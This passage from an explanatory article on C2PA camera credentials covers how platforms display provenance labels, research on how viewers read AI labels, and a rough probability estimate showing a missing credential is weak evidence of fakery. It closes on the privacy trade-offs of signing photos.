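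Sony's web reports avoid the problem because the photographer posts a link to a page that Sony hosts, which compression can't damage. The viewer has to click the link and judge by eye whether the picture in the post is the one in the report.

### What viewers see

YouTube can label footage "Captured with a camera" if supported cameras and software have attached the right metadata. According to PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024), published when the label was introduced, it appears under "How this content was made" in a video's expanded description, so viewers who don't open the description don't see it.

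In May 2026 YouTube began adding AI labels automatically and made them easier to see, placing them above the description on long videos and as an overlay on Shorts, according to EMARKETER's *YouTube’s automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust*. Creators can dispute a label unless the video was made with YouTube's own tools or has C2PA metadata confirming that it is entirely AI-generated. Treating such a credential as conclusive is sensible because few people would forge one to make real footage look fake.

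Viewers can also upload a file to a free checking tool that C2PA recommends. It reports "trusted" if the credential is intact and the signer is on C2PA's list of approved signers, and "valid" if the credential is intact but the signer may not be on the list. Someone unfamiliar with the scheme could easily think "valid" is the stronger result. Golaszewski and colleagues add that C2PA's supporters have sometimes overstated what the technology delivers, so the public may trust its signals more than it should.

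Most research on how people read labels concerns AI labels, so it applies to camera labels only by analogy. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) compared ten label designs in an experiment. Every design led participants to believe that the content was AI-generated or edited, but their trust in the label varied by design. In another experiment, labels lowered trust in news headlines, even true ones, because readers assumed that AI had written the whole article. A similar study found no significant effect on how accurate or credible people thought articles were.

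Readers also interpret a label in light of the items around it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a study in which participants read identical human-written Airbnb profiles, some attributed to AI. The attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. The paper also reports that the implied truth effect, which Google's engineers cited against labelling only AI pictures, persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy. This suggests that telling people most real photos have no credential might not stop them from drawing conclusions when one is missing.

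Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which AI-labelled content attracted less engagement, although the comparison of ten designs found no such effect. If labels do reduce engagement, creators have a reason to strip credentials before a platform reads them.

### A rough estimate of the whole chain

Multiplying the shares gives a rough estimate of what fraction of genuine photos reach a viewer who reads a camera label on them, but most of the shares have to be assumed.

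The mix of phones in use changes more slowly than the mix on sale. If 2 per cent of phones sold sign every photo and owners keep each phone for four years, then two years after signing models first go on sale, about 1 per cent of phones in use sign, because only half were bought in that time. If every new phone signed, the figure would be 50 per cent.

| Link | Signing phones are 2% of sales | Every new phone signs | Basis |
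|---|---|---|---|
| The phone signs the photo | 1% | 50% | Assumed |
| The credential survives editing and messaging until upload | 70% | 70% | Assumed |
| The platform reads it and shows a label | 61% | 61% | Measured by Rijsbosch and colleagues, but for AI files |
| The viewer notices and reads the label | 10% | 10% | Assumed |
| All four | 0.04% | 2.1% | Product |

In the first case, someone would read a camera label in about 4 of every 10,000 views of a genuine photo. The figure for the third link is probably too high, because platforms have been looking for AI marks, not camera marks. If a platform raised the last link from 10 to 50 per cent by showing a label on the photo itself, either result would be five times as high.

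The calculation also assumes that the links are independent, but they may not be. The result would be higher if people who bought a phone because it signs photos took care to send files intact, or if Google favoured credentials from its own phones on its own services. But with the assumed 1 per cent, 99 of every 100 genuine photos would arrive without a camera label even if every other link worked perfectly.

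### What a missing credential shows

A missing credential is evidence of a fake only to the extent that genuine photos usually have one. Let f be the share of pictures that are fake, and c the share of genuine photos that reach the viewer with a visible credential. If no fake has a camera credential, the chance that a picture without one is fake is

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − c))

Suppose 10 per cent of the pictures are fake. In the first case in the table, c, the share of genuine photos that arrive with credentials, is 0.01 × 0.7 × 0.61, or about 0.4 per cent. The chance that an unlabelled picture is fake is then 10.04 per cent, so the viewer learns almost nothing from the missing credential. If half of all phones signed, c would be 21 per cent and the chance 12.4 per cent. If every phone signed but files and platforms still lost credentials at the same rate, the chance would be only 16 per cent.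 An unlabelled picture would be more likely fake than not only if more than about 89 per cent of genuine photos arrived with credentials.

A credential can be informative long before most images carry one. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) recommends concentrating on material where authenticity matters most, such as official announcements, election information and evidence. A newspaper controls the whole route that its staff's pictures take, so it can give staff cameras that sign their images and find out why a file arrived without a credential. It has no such control over pictures that readers send in.

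C2PA advises organisations to treat content with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously", but the two cases are very different. An invalid credential shows that something has changed or gone wrong since signing, though the cause can be an innocent resize. A missing one usually shows only that the picture came from an ordinary phone or went through an ordinary website. Caution is reasonable for any picture from a stranger, but a missing credential is little reason for more.

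A stricter rule of distrusting every unsigned photo would have a very high false positive rate. It would reject 99.6 per cent of genuine photos in the table's first case, and still 79 per cent if half of all phones signed. These errors would affect some people more than others. A tenant with a six-year-old phone, for example, could not provide a signed photo of mould for a complaint without buying a new phone. The rule would also reject all archive photos from before credentials existed, yet a forger with a compromised Android phone could still get a fake accepted.

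A rule that accepts only photos with valid credentials would reject untouched photos from a Galaxy S25, which have none, and accept pictures altered with Samsung's AI tools, which do. Readers would have to check what a credential records as well as whether one exists.

Arosha Bandara of the Open University, who studies AI labelling, warned in The Washington Post of a "potential dystopia" in which people mistrust all photography until somebody authenticates it. Insurers and housing offices would be fairer if they accepted a credential as one kind of support among others and, when a photo has none, asked for the phone, other photos from the same day or a witness.

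### Privacy and the option not to sign

Some people have good reasons not to attach a credential. Products can record who made a picture, where, when and on what equipment, according to *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a review of the standard published by the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group. The standard lets people remove only some of this information later, and C2PA's own document on possible harms warns that removed information "may still be accessible". The document also acknowledges that state actors could abuse the system, and that people could lose control over their personal information or have their speech suppressed. A government could, for example, allow newspapers to publish only photos with a named, verified creator.

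C2PA's specifications call on products to let creators and publishers opt in, as Kaye and Dixon acknowledge. The core specification also leaves out personal identity, so a credential can be valid without the photographer's name. A separate group maintains an extension for people and organisations that want to prove who they are. These provisions answer the complaint that C2PA forces photographers to identify themselves, but Kaye and Dixon point out that a company's implementation could override the guidance.

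Pixel owners can't choose whether their photos are signed, but the signature doesn't reveal the owner or the individual phone to a viewer. Sony's customers can choose whether to sign, but a Camera Verify report shows who issued it. A photographer at a protest might well prefer the Pixel's compulsory signing to Sony's voluntary signing because it doesn't identify them.

Adding credentials also becomes less voluntary as viewers come to expect them. Kaye and Dixon note that the absence of C2PA metadata can count against a file when software uses the metadata to assess trust. If websites or officials adopted C2PA's advice as a firm rule, an activist who left out a credential for safety would lose credibility. C2PA can keep signing optional in its specification, but it cannot control how others treat people who decline.

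One-time certificates like the Pixel's stop viewers from linking photos, but the company that issued them can still trace each certificate, even if the credential carries no name (Paquin, *Privacy for C2PA signers*, 2026).

Paquin suggests adding support for a cryptographic method called BBS, which the internet's main standards body is reviewing. An issuer signs facts about the phone, such as its model and security level. For each photo, the phone derives a new proof that reveals only the chosen facts and shows that an approved issuer signed them. Viewers could check the proof without learning which phone produced it, and the issuer could not match the proof to the credential it had issued. But an issuer that discovered a forged photo could no longer identify and revoke the certificate used to sign it.
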